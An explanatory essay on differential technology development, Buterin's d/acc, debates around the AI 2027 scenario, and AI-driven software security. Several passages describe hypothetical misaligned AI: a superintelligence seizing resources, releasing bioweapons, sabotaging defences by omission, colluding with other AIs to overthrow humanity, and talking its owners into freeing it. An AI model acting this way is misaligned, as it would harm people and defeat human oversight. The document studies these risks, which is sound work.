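*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns Bostrom's principle into an approach for governments, research funders and companies. A planner forecasts which technologies will raise a risk and looks for others that would lower it. The planner then chooses ways to change their relative timing, and aims to have the protection in place some time before the danger arrives. Sandberg co-wrote the paper and draws on it in his chapter.

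Sandberg's clearest example is the preparation for quantum computers, which, once fully developed, will be able to break nearly all current encryption. Because researchers foresaw this, they could design encryption that withstands it, and organisations including Google and the US National Security Agency are racing to deploy it. The new encryption must be in use well before the first capable quantum computer, because anyone who stores encrypted messages today could read them once such a computer exists.

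The most direct way to change the order in which technologies arrive is to fund research, and academics readily move to topics that have funding. Regulation can slow a risky technology or require a protective one. Liability law makes developers pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to find safer designs. Norms also matter. The treaty against biological weapons has no enforcement body, but Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against these weapons has helped to limit their spread.

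Sandbrink and colleagues divide protective technologies into three classes:

- **Safety technologies** modify the risky technology itself. One AI example is training that makes a language model refuse to help design a pathogen.
- **Defensive technologies** reduce the risk without modifying the risky technology. If companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders, they can stop a customer who got the design of a pathogen from an AI model, whether or not the model had safeguards.
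- **Substitute technologies** provide similar benefits at less risk, as solar power does for coal. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, suggest favouring AI agents built around language models, whose intermediate steps people can read, over agents trained end to end, which are less transparent.

Safety technologies often do little good if they come late. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use. The armed forces resented them, so installation lagged for years, and Sandberg cites a report that officers may have deliberately set the codes to zeros.

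The original 2022 version of the paper proposed differential technology development as a principle of responsible innovation. A later revision calls it "one lens" for generating options, which governments should then assess more broadly. This more modest claim is easier to defend because forecasts about technology often go wrong. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), also changed the name.

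### An example with dates

Suppose a dangerous technology is due in year 10 and the defence against it in year 14, leaving four years of exposure, each with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. These figures are invented to illustrate what each kind of action does.

| Plan | Threat arrives | Defence arrives | Exposed years | Chance of catastrophe in those years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 18.5% |
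| Delay the threat by two years | Year 12 | Year 14 | 2 | 9.8% |
| Hasten the defence by two years | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 9.8% |
| Do both | Year 12 | Year 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Delay both by two years | Year 12 | Year 16 | 4 | 18.5% |
| Develop everything twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 | 9.8% |

Delaying the threat by a year shortens the period of exposure as much as speeding up the defence by a year. But a delay also postpones whatever good the dangerous technology would have done, and it works only if everyone who could build the technology complies. Speeding up the defence mostly costs money, though some steps, such as clinical trials, are hard to hurry.

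The defence will probably be imperfect. If it cuts the annual risk from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of reaching year 50 without a catastrophe rises from 68 per cent if nobody acts to 83 per cent if both plans succeed. But after year 14, the annual risk is the same in both cases. Changing the order removes the extra danger of the exposed years, which is a lasting gain, but it leaves the remaining annual risk of 0.5 per cent, and if that never falls, catastrophe is still certain in the end.

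Planning for a defence to arrive at the same time as the threat would also be a mistake, because the dates are uncertain. Suppose the threat is equally likely to arrive in year 8 or year 16. The average is year 12, but a defence that arrives then leaves a 50% chance of four years without protection. To rule that out, the defence has to be ready by year 8.

The last row of the table is an argument for speeding up everything. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a related case with a model in which large organisations gain new capabilities T years before small ones. If science advances at a rate g per year, the large organisations are ahead by a factor of (1 + g)^T. The model assumes that protection draws on all the capabilities of large organisations and that attacks draw on those of small ones, so faster science favours protection. With a lag of 20 years,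 raising g from 2 to 4 per cent increases the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities by 47 per cent.

AI could weaken this effect by giving small groups early access to advanced capabilities. If it gave them half of what they would otherwise have to wait for, the same rise in growth would improve the ratio by only about 15 per cent. The model also assumes that the lag stays the same when science speeds up. Defences may not speed up as much as threats do. Suppose the defence in the example with dates needs six years of research and eight of trials and construction. If AI doubles only the speed of research, the threat arrives in year 5 and the defence in year 11, so the exposed interval grows from four years to six.

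Comparing the arrival dates of one threat and one defence also understates the difficulty, because there may be many threats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a pessimistic assessment of relying on faster defences, because they would have to work in every relevant domain, including against every weapon of mass destruction. For example, a vaccine that arrives on time would not protect a power grid. The paper accepts that the approach could avoid some of the risks.

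### Poor forecasts and dual use

Sandberg uses two stories to show how badly even experts can judge what a technology will do. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers used his book to help develop the stealth bomber.

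He argues that forecasting is more reliable when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than conventional weapons, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Forecasts are also easier when a technology improves along a smooth trend, or spreads slowly enough for people to see its effects.

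Even a good technical forecast may not settle whether a technology will reduce or increase risk. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles, which sounds purely defensive, would make an American first strike more likely by protecting the United States from retaliation. Some people told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces were obviously protective because they could help humans keep up with AI, while others told him they were obviously dangerous. Bostrom recommended surveillance in 2002 as a way to reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen considers this ambiguity a major problem because funders now pay for projects in the name of differential technology development, and some of those projects could do harm. He has no full solution, but he recommends that independent people with varied views regularly reassess each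 project.

Sandberg replies that people often agree more about what makes things safer than about whether a new technology is good or bad. He recommends choosing protective technologies that act directly on the problem, have effects people can measure without much controversy, and improve on something that already exists. Screening DNA orders meets all three conditions. General-purpose technologies such as AI are much harder to judge, so the method works better for choosing defences against particular uses of AI than for deciding whether a given advance in AI will make the world safer overall.

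Expanding a technology gradually makes forecasts less important. In the model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), slow expansion lets a regulator learn whether a technology is harmful while it is still small. It also gives people time to reduce the harm, which may be harder to do at a large scale. But going slowly can increase the risk if protective work makes little progress in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a rule that slows AI development to keep its risk under a ceiling. When safety research was only a quarter as productive as in the paper's main case, the rule raised the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because development spent longer at a lower but still dangerous level of risk.

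### Other countries and lone actors

A country that restricts a technology may only push the work elsewhere. In 1996 Congress barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but private funders continued to support embryonic stem cell research. Several American states later paid for it to keep researchers from moving abroad.

Some technologies have a bottleneck that a few governments can control. Nielsen's example is ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits on computer chips. The United States has pressed ASML to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that the company has an enormous lead and is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks catching up might take well over a decade.

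Rivals also don't always rush ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing over a risky technology. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state uses the technology only if it catches up. A leader that slows down alone may therefore let its rival catch up, causing the reckless use the leader wants to avoid.

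McAleese considers slowing AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology together, because delaying AI alone would leave humanity to face the other two without AI's help. He thinks this may be too hard to coordinate, but that delaying AI alone by an extra year might still be worthwhile, because he considers AI the most dangerous of the three.

Individual laboratories pose a similar problem. Suppose ten laboratories could each release a harmful technology, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 40 per cent, or 92 per cent with fifty laboratories. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse.

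Sandberg points out that the unilateralist's curse helps protective work. If ten funders each have an independent 20 per cent chance of backing a useful defence, the chance that at least one will is 89 per cent. This is a good reason to put more effort into speeding up defences than into slowing down threats. The argument is stronger for inventing a defence than for deploying it, because one foundation can pay to develop a vaccine but can't vaccinate the world.

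Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also prefer speeding up protective technologies, partly because this antagonises fewer people. They warn that the gains may not last, because companies might soon have done the same work anyway or a new generation of AI might make it obsolete. A temporary gain can still be valuable if it comes at a crucial moment or leads to further progress. Work on protective AI tools might also speed up AI in general. They expect this effect to be very small for tools that help people negotiate, but possibly significant for tools that automate research.

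### Market safety, non-market safety and coceleration

Protective technologies need special support despite their usefulness, Nielsen argues, because markets supply some kinds of safety very well and others badly. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year. Sales never recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer jets. Customers could see the danger and would suffer from it themselves, so companies had a strong reason to remove it.

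Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread across people who didn't buy the product. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These were safer for customers but damaged the ozone layer. It was decades before anyone understood the damage, and dealing with it took an international treaty. The chemical company Du Pont was the largest maker of CFCs, but it came to support the change because it expected to sell substitutes, which it had started looking for more than a decade before the treaty.

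Nielsen defines the non-market parts of safety as those that companies have no short-term commercial interest in supplying. AI companies have good reason to stop a chatbot from insulting its users or ignoring their instructions, but much less reason to pay for defences against a pathogen that somebody designs with a competitor's model. Nielsen adds that when companies do supply safety, it makes their products more attractive and so may speed up AI development.

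Governments could change these incentives with liability laws or a tax on dangerous AI systems. Nielsen favours working on such a tax but admits the right rate would be very hard to set. Even for carbon dioxide, whose emissions are measurable, official US estimates of the harm done by a tonne have ranged from less than $10 under Donald Trump to about $50 under Barack Obama and over $200 under Joe Biden.

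Nielsen proposed coceleration, which means advancing safety and capability together, as an alternative both to accelerating AI while denying the risk and to believing that stopping is the only hope. Safety here includes safety that markets don't provide and protections outside the AI systems, such as better institutions and monitoring for new diseases. Coceleration is compatible with holding some research back, since Nielsen still wants society to forestall recipes for ruin.

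Whether it is enough for safety and capability to advance at the same pace depends on where they start. In the example with dates, bringing both the threat and the defence forward by two years would still leave four years without a defence, only sooner. If the threat came two years early, the defence would have to come six years early to arrive at the same time.

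## d/acc: favouring defence and spreading power

Bostrom's principle would allow one government to control every protective technology, an outcome Vitalik Buterin wants to rule out. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), the essay that launched d/acc, he complained that too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping that it behaves well. He therefore wants defences that people can use without depending on a central authority.

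Buterin wrote the essay a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology, and he shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. Life expectancy dipped during the world wars, but the gains from food, sanitation and medicine over the past century were far larger. Buterin thinks that delaying such gains by even a decade does great harm. But he doesn't believe that the pursuit of profit alone will lead people to develop the right technologies.

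### Why Buterin treats superintelligence differently

Buterin sees AI as a new kind of mind that could overtake human minds, and compares its arrival to humans surpassing monkeys or multicellular life surpassing single-celled life. People who dismiss worries about AI often treat it as one more invention, like the printing press, contraception or the aeroplane, and pessimists were wrong about those. If Buterin is right, the pessimists' mistakes about ordinary inventions are weak evidence that worries about AI are wrong too.

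He thinks that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or severe climate change would leave some places able to rebuild, but a superintelligence that turned against people might leave no survivors. Gathering resources and protecting itself would help a superintelligence achieve almost any goal, and people live among those resources and could threaten its safety.

Even a superintelligence that spared humanity might leave people with nothing to decide. When Buterin asked for fiction depicting a world with superintelligence that would be worth living in, the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live in comfort while machines called Minds run everything. Buterin likens these humans to pets. He also doubts that humans could stay in charge just by giving orders, suggesting that an adult legally owned by an eight-year-old could probably talk the child into setting them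 free. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, found this plausible but incomplete, because chess is very competitive and programs play it far better than people, yet humans still run the world championship. This example offers limited reassurance, since a chess program does nothing except play chess.

AI could also free human rulers from their dependence on other people. The emperor of a large country had to rely on distant officials, who could ignore him, and on soldiers, who could refuse to fire. In 2023 OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees. Buterin fears that AI would similarly let an elite of 500, or a board of five, control a country.

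This is why Buterin distrusts proposals for a single international project to build superintelligence. In nine online polls he ran, most respondents preferred delaying advanced AI by a decade to letting one company, government or international body monopolise it. Nielsen pointed out that Buterin's followers tend to want alternatives to state-run money, so their dislike of central control is unsurprising.

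### Why easy defence might favour free societies

Switzerland gives much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. Buterin credits its survival partly to good political strategy and partly to its mountains, because communities that are hard to conquer can govern themselves without a strong ruler to protect them. He sees the open Eurasian steppe as the opposite case. He expects places that are easy to attack to go through a war of all against all and then be ruled by the strongest.

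Technology can provide some of the protection that mountains do. Secure software gives governments less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers, and fast vaccines give them less reason to pursue people who spread a disease. Buterin also thinks that groups without a central authority are bad at punishing harmful behaviour. For example, many people hated his proposal to let people in an Ethereum community crowdfunding scheme pay to take money away from projects they disliked.

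A few mountain societies are weak evidence for a general law of politics. Medieval castles also made defence easier, but they helped lords dominate everyone else. Buterin acknowledges the difference and says he wants Swiss-style defence, not the feudal kind. The example of castles suggests that who controls a defence matters at least as much as how well it works.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides physical defence by scale, and defence of information by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. For example, nearly everyone agrees who did wrong when someone empties a stranger's bank account, but people may disagree when someone spreads a disputed political claim.

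| Kind of defence | Main dangers | Example | How it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War and the collapse of supply chains | Starlink satellite internet | Kept Ukraine connected during the war |
| Small-scale physical | Natural and engineered diseases, and later nanotechnology | Air filters | Remove viruses before people breathe them in |
| Cyber | Hacking, fraud and spying | Zero-knowledge proofs | Let people prove, for example, that they are citizens of a country without revealing who they are |
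| Info | Deception and manipulation | Community Notes on Twitter | Displays corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve |

The large-scale entry includes civilian technology that helps people live without long supply chains. Buterin values this because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, not from the blast and initial radiation.

Dual use is a problem for d/acc too. Nielsen points out that many countries with nuclear weapons describe them as defensive, and that a group can cause deaths by withholding a vaccine, even though that doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin accepts that the line between defensive and offensive technology is blurred, but replies that freedom and equality also have blurred boundaries and are still useful principles.

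### Liability and a pause for short timelines

Buterin found that the most compelling criticism of the 2023 essay came from people working on AI safety. They said the world could build all these defences if it had half a century to prepare, but superintelligence might be only about six years away, in which case someone also has to slow the dangerous technology down. In *d/acc*, a review of the programme's first year, Buterin (2025) asked what regulation he would support if superintelligence might be five years away.

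Buterin wanted rules that would not quickly go out of date and would also apply to the armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe. California's failed bill SB-1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, well below that threshold.

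Buterin prefers liability rules, which would make people pay for damage done with AI. Users decide what an AI system does, so making them liable would favour tools that respond to their users over systems that act alone. But many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service might have to share the cost. He also proposes making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A power company or a laboratory would then have a financial reason to secure its machines, whoever built the AI system.

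This partly answers Nielsen's complaint that the 2023 essay never specified how to change the market so that safety is profitable. But liability works best for harms that companies can afford to pay for. A company that would go bankrupt over a billion-dollar accident has no further financial reason to prevent a trillion-dollar one, and no one could sue after human extinction.

Buterin would add a "soft pause" if he were convinced that liability was too weak. This is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by about 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment. New industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies. At least one of these bodies would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine,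 so the bodies couldn't stop most of the world's computers while keeping one army's running. The scheme would exempt consumer devices.

The size of the cut matches its length reasonably well. If better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result tenfold each year, developers left with a tenth of their computing power would regain their earlier capabilities after one year, and those left with a hundredth after two. But the signatures can't produce a 90 per cent cut until machines with the chip supply at least 90 per cent of the world's computing power, so governments would have to adopt the scheme well before they needed it.

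Buterin calls liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" because he expects a laptop to match what a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Both are meant to buy time for the defences. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

### Could better defences stop a hostile superintelligence?

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI system called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors.

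Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, expected superintelligence later than in the AI 2027 scenario but accepted its dates for the sake of argument. He objected that the attacker in the scenario becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though people have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI system can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

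He roughly estimates that cleaner air would cut the transmission of airborne disease fourfold, that people learning at once that they are infected would cut it threefold, and that strengthening the airways' immune defences would cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these would make an 18-fold cut, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. Devices that continually sequence the viruses in the air would also make it hard for a new one to spread unnoticed. The 18-fold cut depends on very wide adoption. If only half of all transmission would otherwise have happened in buildings with cleaner air, the cleaner air would cut total transmission only 1.6-fold, and the combined cut would be about sevenfold.

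Buterin concedes that these measures would fail if Consensus-1 already controlled everyone's security forces, could disable every country's defences by hacking, or could persuade people not to defend themselves. He thinks control of the security forces depends on whether governments choose to all rely on one supplier or to use local and open-source systems.

He expects defenders against hacking to have the advantage in the long run, a view he took further in 2026 with his claims about provably secure software. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws, but if everyone had one, developers could remove the flaws before releasing their software. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent AI copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. His evidence from present trends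 is less persuasive, because it is a graph of falling bug rates implied by a survey he had an AI research tool carry out.

To protect people from AI persuasion, Buterin wants less uniform media and personal AI systems, loyal to their users, that check claims and warn of manipulation. People facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an analyst only slightly less intelligent. He admits that getting everyone to use such a system within a few years would be very hard, but thinks it might be enough if politicians, civil servants and key people in companies did.

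He wants to make a biological attack likely enough to fail, at least in part, that an AI system already in a powerful position wouldn't risk it. He doesn't claim that humans would win a biological war cleanly. Deterrence could work against an AI system with a lot to lose. But one willing to wait could attack later, when its chances were better, so the defences would have to keep improving as the attacker did.

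### What if every powerful AI system is hostile?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objected that the scenario contains no loyal AI system to install the filters or analyse the propaganda, because nobody learns in time how to make AI systems loyal to anyone. He imagines the leading AI companies absorbing, recruiting or crushing their rivals, so that almost all the new technology of 2028 and 2029 comes from misaligned systems. He argued that even if France had a power grid that no superintelligence could hack, it would still have to defeat a robot army built by the American and Chinese economies.

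In comments on the same page, Abram Demski pointed out that if hostile AI systems were developing the defences, they could leave out any that threatened their plans, or build them badly. Tom Davidson thought that staff at an AI company might catch this. They could ask the AI system for the 50 most promising defensive projects, get another 50 from human experts, and treat an important omission from the AI system's list as a sign of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that an omission would convince enough people, because experts disagree about priorities anyway. But he accepted that things would be different at a company whose leaders and staff all distrusted their AI system.

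Having several AI systems to choose from might not help either. Lukas Finnveden expected that misaligned superintelligences could join forces, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson replied that one of them might prefer to inform on the others for a reward, and that humans could back their promises with courts, which conspirators can't use. Thane Ruthenis answered that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was keeping to it.

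The dispute depends largely on whether at least one of the strongest AI systems is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its makers intend. If five companies each have an independent 30 per cent chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent. But Demski expects companies to use similar methods and data, even if there are hundreds of them. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30 per cent.

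A single aligned system might not be enough if it came late. Kokotajlo fears that a hostile system with a six-month lead would win. Davidson thinks six months matters less, because building physical infrastructure takes years. If he is right, better defences would let the world survive with only one aligned system among several strong ones, which he takes as a reason not to merge all the projects into one. Such defences could reduce the number of developers who have to get alignment right, though at least one still would.

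### Where defence and decentralisation conflict

Some effective defences rely on central control. Under Buterin's soft pause, most of the world's AI hardware would need signatures from three international bodies to keep running, so any one of them could stop it by refusing to sign. He limits the danger by making the pause temporary and applying it to everyone equally, but the pause still departs from his usual preference for tools that people control themselves.

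Surveillance is a harder case. Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down every wolf, partly because a hostile AI system that captured a worldwide surveillance network could use it as a weapon. Kokotajlo agrees that armour is better where practical, but points out that societies catch murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggest that AI monitors could watch for threats and then have their memories wiped, which might protect privacy, though someone would still have to verify that the memories were gone.

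Spreading power also spreads the ability to attack. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable AI models to make it easier for malicious groups to develop biological weapons. They add that threats of retaliation won't deter a suicide terrorist, so the defences themselves have to work. Buterin replies that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, and that others need access to strong AI to keep up. He does not conclude that open release alone justifies speeding up frontier AI. His argument is much stronger for threats from a dominant company or AI system than for threats from a small group that needs to release a pathogen successfully only once.

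Decentralisation is also hard to preserve. Buterin stresses that he and others in the Ethereum community had to make a deliberate, coordinated effort to reduce their network's dependence on a single program, Prysm, whose share fell from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent. He worries that nobody could restore the balance once one superintelligence had pulled ahead. Nielsen is also very sceptical that power would stay divided, because information industries so often have one dominant winner. He adds that publishing a program's code gives most people little control over it, because few have the skill or time to change it. A device can also be decentralised in use but not in manufacture. A household can run on its own solar panels, for example, but needs a large factory to make them.

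### Who would pay for the defences, and keep paying?

Buterin's commitment to openness makes defences harder to fund. Balvi, a fund he supports, requires the projects it pays for to be open source, but companies find it harder to profit from a product that anyone can copy. Buterin acknowledges that the leading vaccines and brain-computer interfaces are proprietary. Nielsen notes that the makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

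One of Buterin's remedies is "deep funding", a method for dividing money among projects that benefit everyone. People are bad at valuing such things directly. In one study, participants offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000. Jurors in deep funding therefore answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models estimate the remaining answers, and the method favours the models that best match the jurors' judgements. Deep funding could help to divide a budget, but it doesn't raise the money.

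Private investors have tried a more commercial approach. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced that the start-up investor Entrepreneur First would run a London programme for founders of defensive technology companies. Matt Clifford, who had helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, contrasted "blunting the spear" through bans and regulation with strengthening the shield. Each company he chose would receive $125,000 for an 8 per cent stake and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. In a separate announcement, Microsoft offered the cohort up to $350,000 in cloud credits and listed its themes as pandemics, cybercrime, AI safety and nuclear threats. Both announcements describe what investors hoped to support, but neither names a company that the programme funded or shows what it achieved.

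Clifford calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch" and gives missile defence as an example. The example is awkward, because some people feared that Reagan's missile shield would encourage a first strike. Start-ups are also likely to do best where customers will pay for their own protection, as many do for cybersecurity. A defence may be possible long before anyone has enough reason to build it. In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, before chatbots began to bring on delusions, nobody had built an AI system to talk people out of them.

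Future generations may also place less value on defence. Buterin says that attempts to slow technology can't last for ever, because whoever finds ways to cheat will get ahead. The same could be true of d/acc if a country gained an advantage by quietly developing offensive technology. A culture that values defence might last, as some religions and democratic traditions have, but it would be more likely to if people also had selfish reasons to maintain it. Buterin argues that technologies for surviving often help people to thrive as well, which would give them one such reason. Solar panels and batteries, for example, support economic growth and keep the lights on when a grid fails. Other defences, such as stocks of masks for a pandemic that may never come, have little everyday use, so a government looking for savings could easily neglect them.

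### Local defences against global threats

A mountain range can protect the people behind it from an army, but not from a pandemic, which can start anywhere and cross the mountains with a single traveller. Some local defences, such as air filters, still help because they protect the people in a building and slow the spread to everyone else, so their benefits add up even without a central plan. Securing a hospital's network protects that hospital, but doesn't stop an attacker from using insecure computers elsewhere.

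In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin argued that defence can fail in one area without disaster, because strength in another can compensate. For example, cannons defeated castles, but he wasn't sure that attackers had gained an advantage in physical warfare overall. His argument is reasonable when different methods of attack serve the same purpose, such as conquering a city. But if an attacker only wants to kill and can choose the weapon, the weakest defence matters most.

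Nielsen thinks d/acc is sensible if the world contains no recipes for ruin. If such recipes exist, he considers it only a good start, because it has no method for keeping people ignorant of them.

Buterin doesn't expect defences alone to be enough in the long run either. In *My techno-optimism* he wrote that someone will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can stop every small group with a few processors, and that people using tools with their hands won't be able to match it. His preferred answer is for humans to merge with AI, starting with tools that keep a person involved at each step, then using brain-computer interfaces that cut the delay between thought and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and perhaps later uploading their minds to computers. He wants a security-focused open-source movement to lead this work, because the technology could read and write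 people's thoughts. But Nielsen expects even open technology to leave control with the few people who can build and modify it. With brain-computer interfaces, those people could gain power over how everyone else thinks.

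## Software security: a head start or a lasting advantage

Computer security offers better evidence than most fields on whether defence can win permanently, because attackers test it every day and people count the results. Buterin is optimistic about defence against hacking in the long run, but most of the evidence so far is about the short run, in which AI companies withhold their strongest models from the public and give chosen defenders access first.

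That early access gives defenders a head start. They can fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools, but the benefit shrinks as the tools spread. To gain a lasting advantage, defenders have to remove opportunities for attack, for example by writing programs in a way that makes a whole class of flaw impossible. Leong's complaint that imperfect defences "only buy time" fairly describes a head start, but it is much less obviously true of removing a class of flaw.

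### How long the head start lasts

People can use a closed AI model only through its developer, who can watch for misuse and ban users. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so users can strip out its safeguards and its developer can't withdraw it after release. Open-weight models help to stop a few companies from controlling AI, but defenders lose their head start once these models match the closed ones that defenders had first.

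Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag between open-weight and closed models in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released that June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

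CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 about equal in cyber ability to a closed model from February 2026. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so Epoch AI's estimate doesn't show that the gap has started to widen again.

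AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. It may hinder attackers less than its length suggests, because open-weight models can be very cheap. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with a closed model.

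The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, has warned organisations not to assume that attackers will be many months behind. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that the Directorate cited research in which cheap open-weight models reproduced many of the discoveries made by Claude Mythos Preview, then one of the strongest closed models. Reproducing a discovery may be much easier than making it, but the warning is a good reason not to plan around the longest estimate of the lag.

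### What defenders did with early access

In April, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, which gave organisations including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation early access to Mythos Preview so they could secure important software. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

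Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 6,202 suspected flaws as serious. Human experts, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 per cent were real and 62 per cent were both real and serious. One flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use and that has a reputation for security. It could have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website.

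Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of the open-source projects, who had fixed 75, or 14 per cent. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some unannounced fixes. But it accepts that there is a bottleneck. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Companies repairing their own code did better, using another of Anthropic's models to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

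Outsiders can't easily check these results, because Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw until users have had time to install the fix. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found the small number of fixes suspicious and objected to having to take the company's word. By September Anthropic claimed 421 fixes in open-source projects, but VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, couldn't reconcile that number with Anthropic's public lists. VulnCheck still considered AI tools extremely useful for finding flaws. There is therefore strong evidence that early access helps people find flaws, but weaker evidence on how much safer it has made the software.

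Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, makes the best case for a larger gain. Using Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla writes that the industry had until then fought attackers to a draw by making attacks on well-defended software so expensive that few could afford them. It now believes that defenders can win "decisively". But Mozilla controls its own code and has a full-time security team, which many open-source projects lack.

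### The time it takes to install a fix

A fix protects nobody until people install it. The telecoms company Verizon studies this every year using a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. In its 2026 report, organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw on the list, up from 32 the year before, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. They fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws, down from 38 per cent, SecurityWeek reported. The typical organisation also had about 50 per cent more listed flaws to fix. CPO Magazine notes that the data end in October 2025, so the slowdown came before the big advances in AI hacking of 2026.

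Developers in Anthropic's project took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. Adding the 43 days organisations take to install a fix brings the total to 57 days, well within the lag of four to seven months. But developers usually get up to 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw. If they use all 90, the total rises to 133 days, which is longer than the lowest estimate of the lag. That total leaves out the time the flaw waits for somebody to check and report it. When Anthropic published its May results, it had another 827 confirmed flaws that it had not yet reported.

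The median also doesn't show how long the slowest organisations take to install fixes. If the lag AISI measured applied here, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI cautions that they might not repeat such a large jump on schedule. An organisation that had not installed the fixes by then would have gained nothing from the head start.

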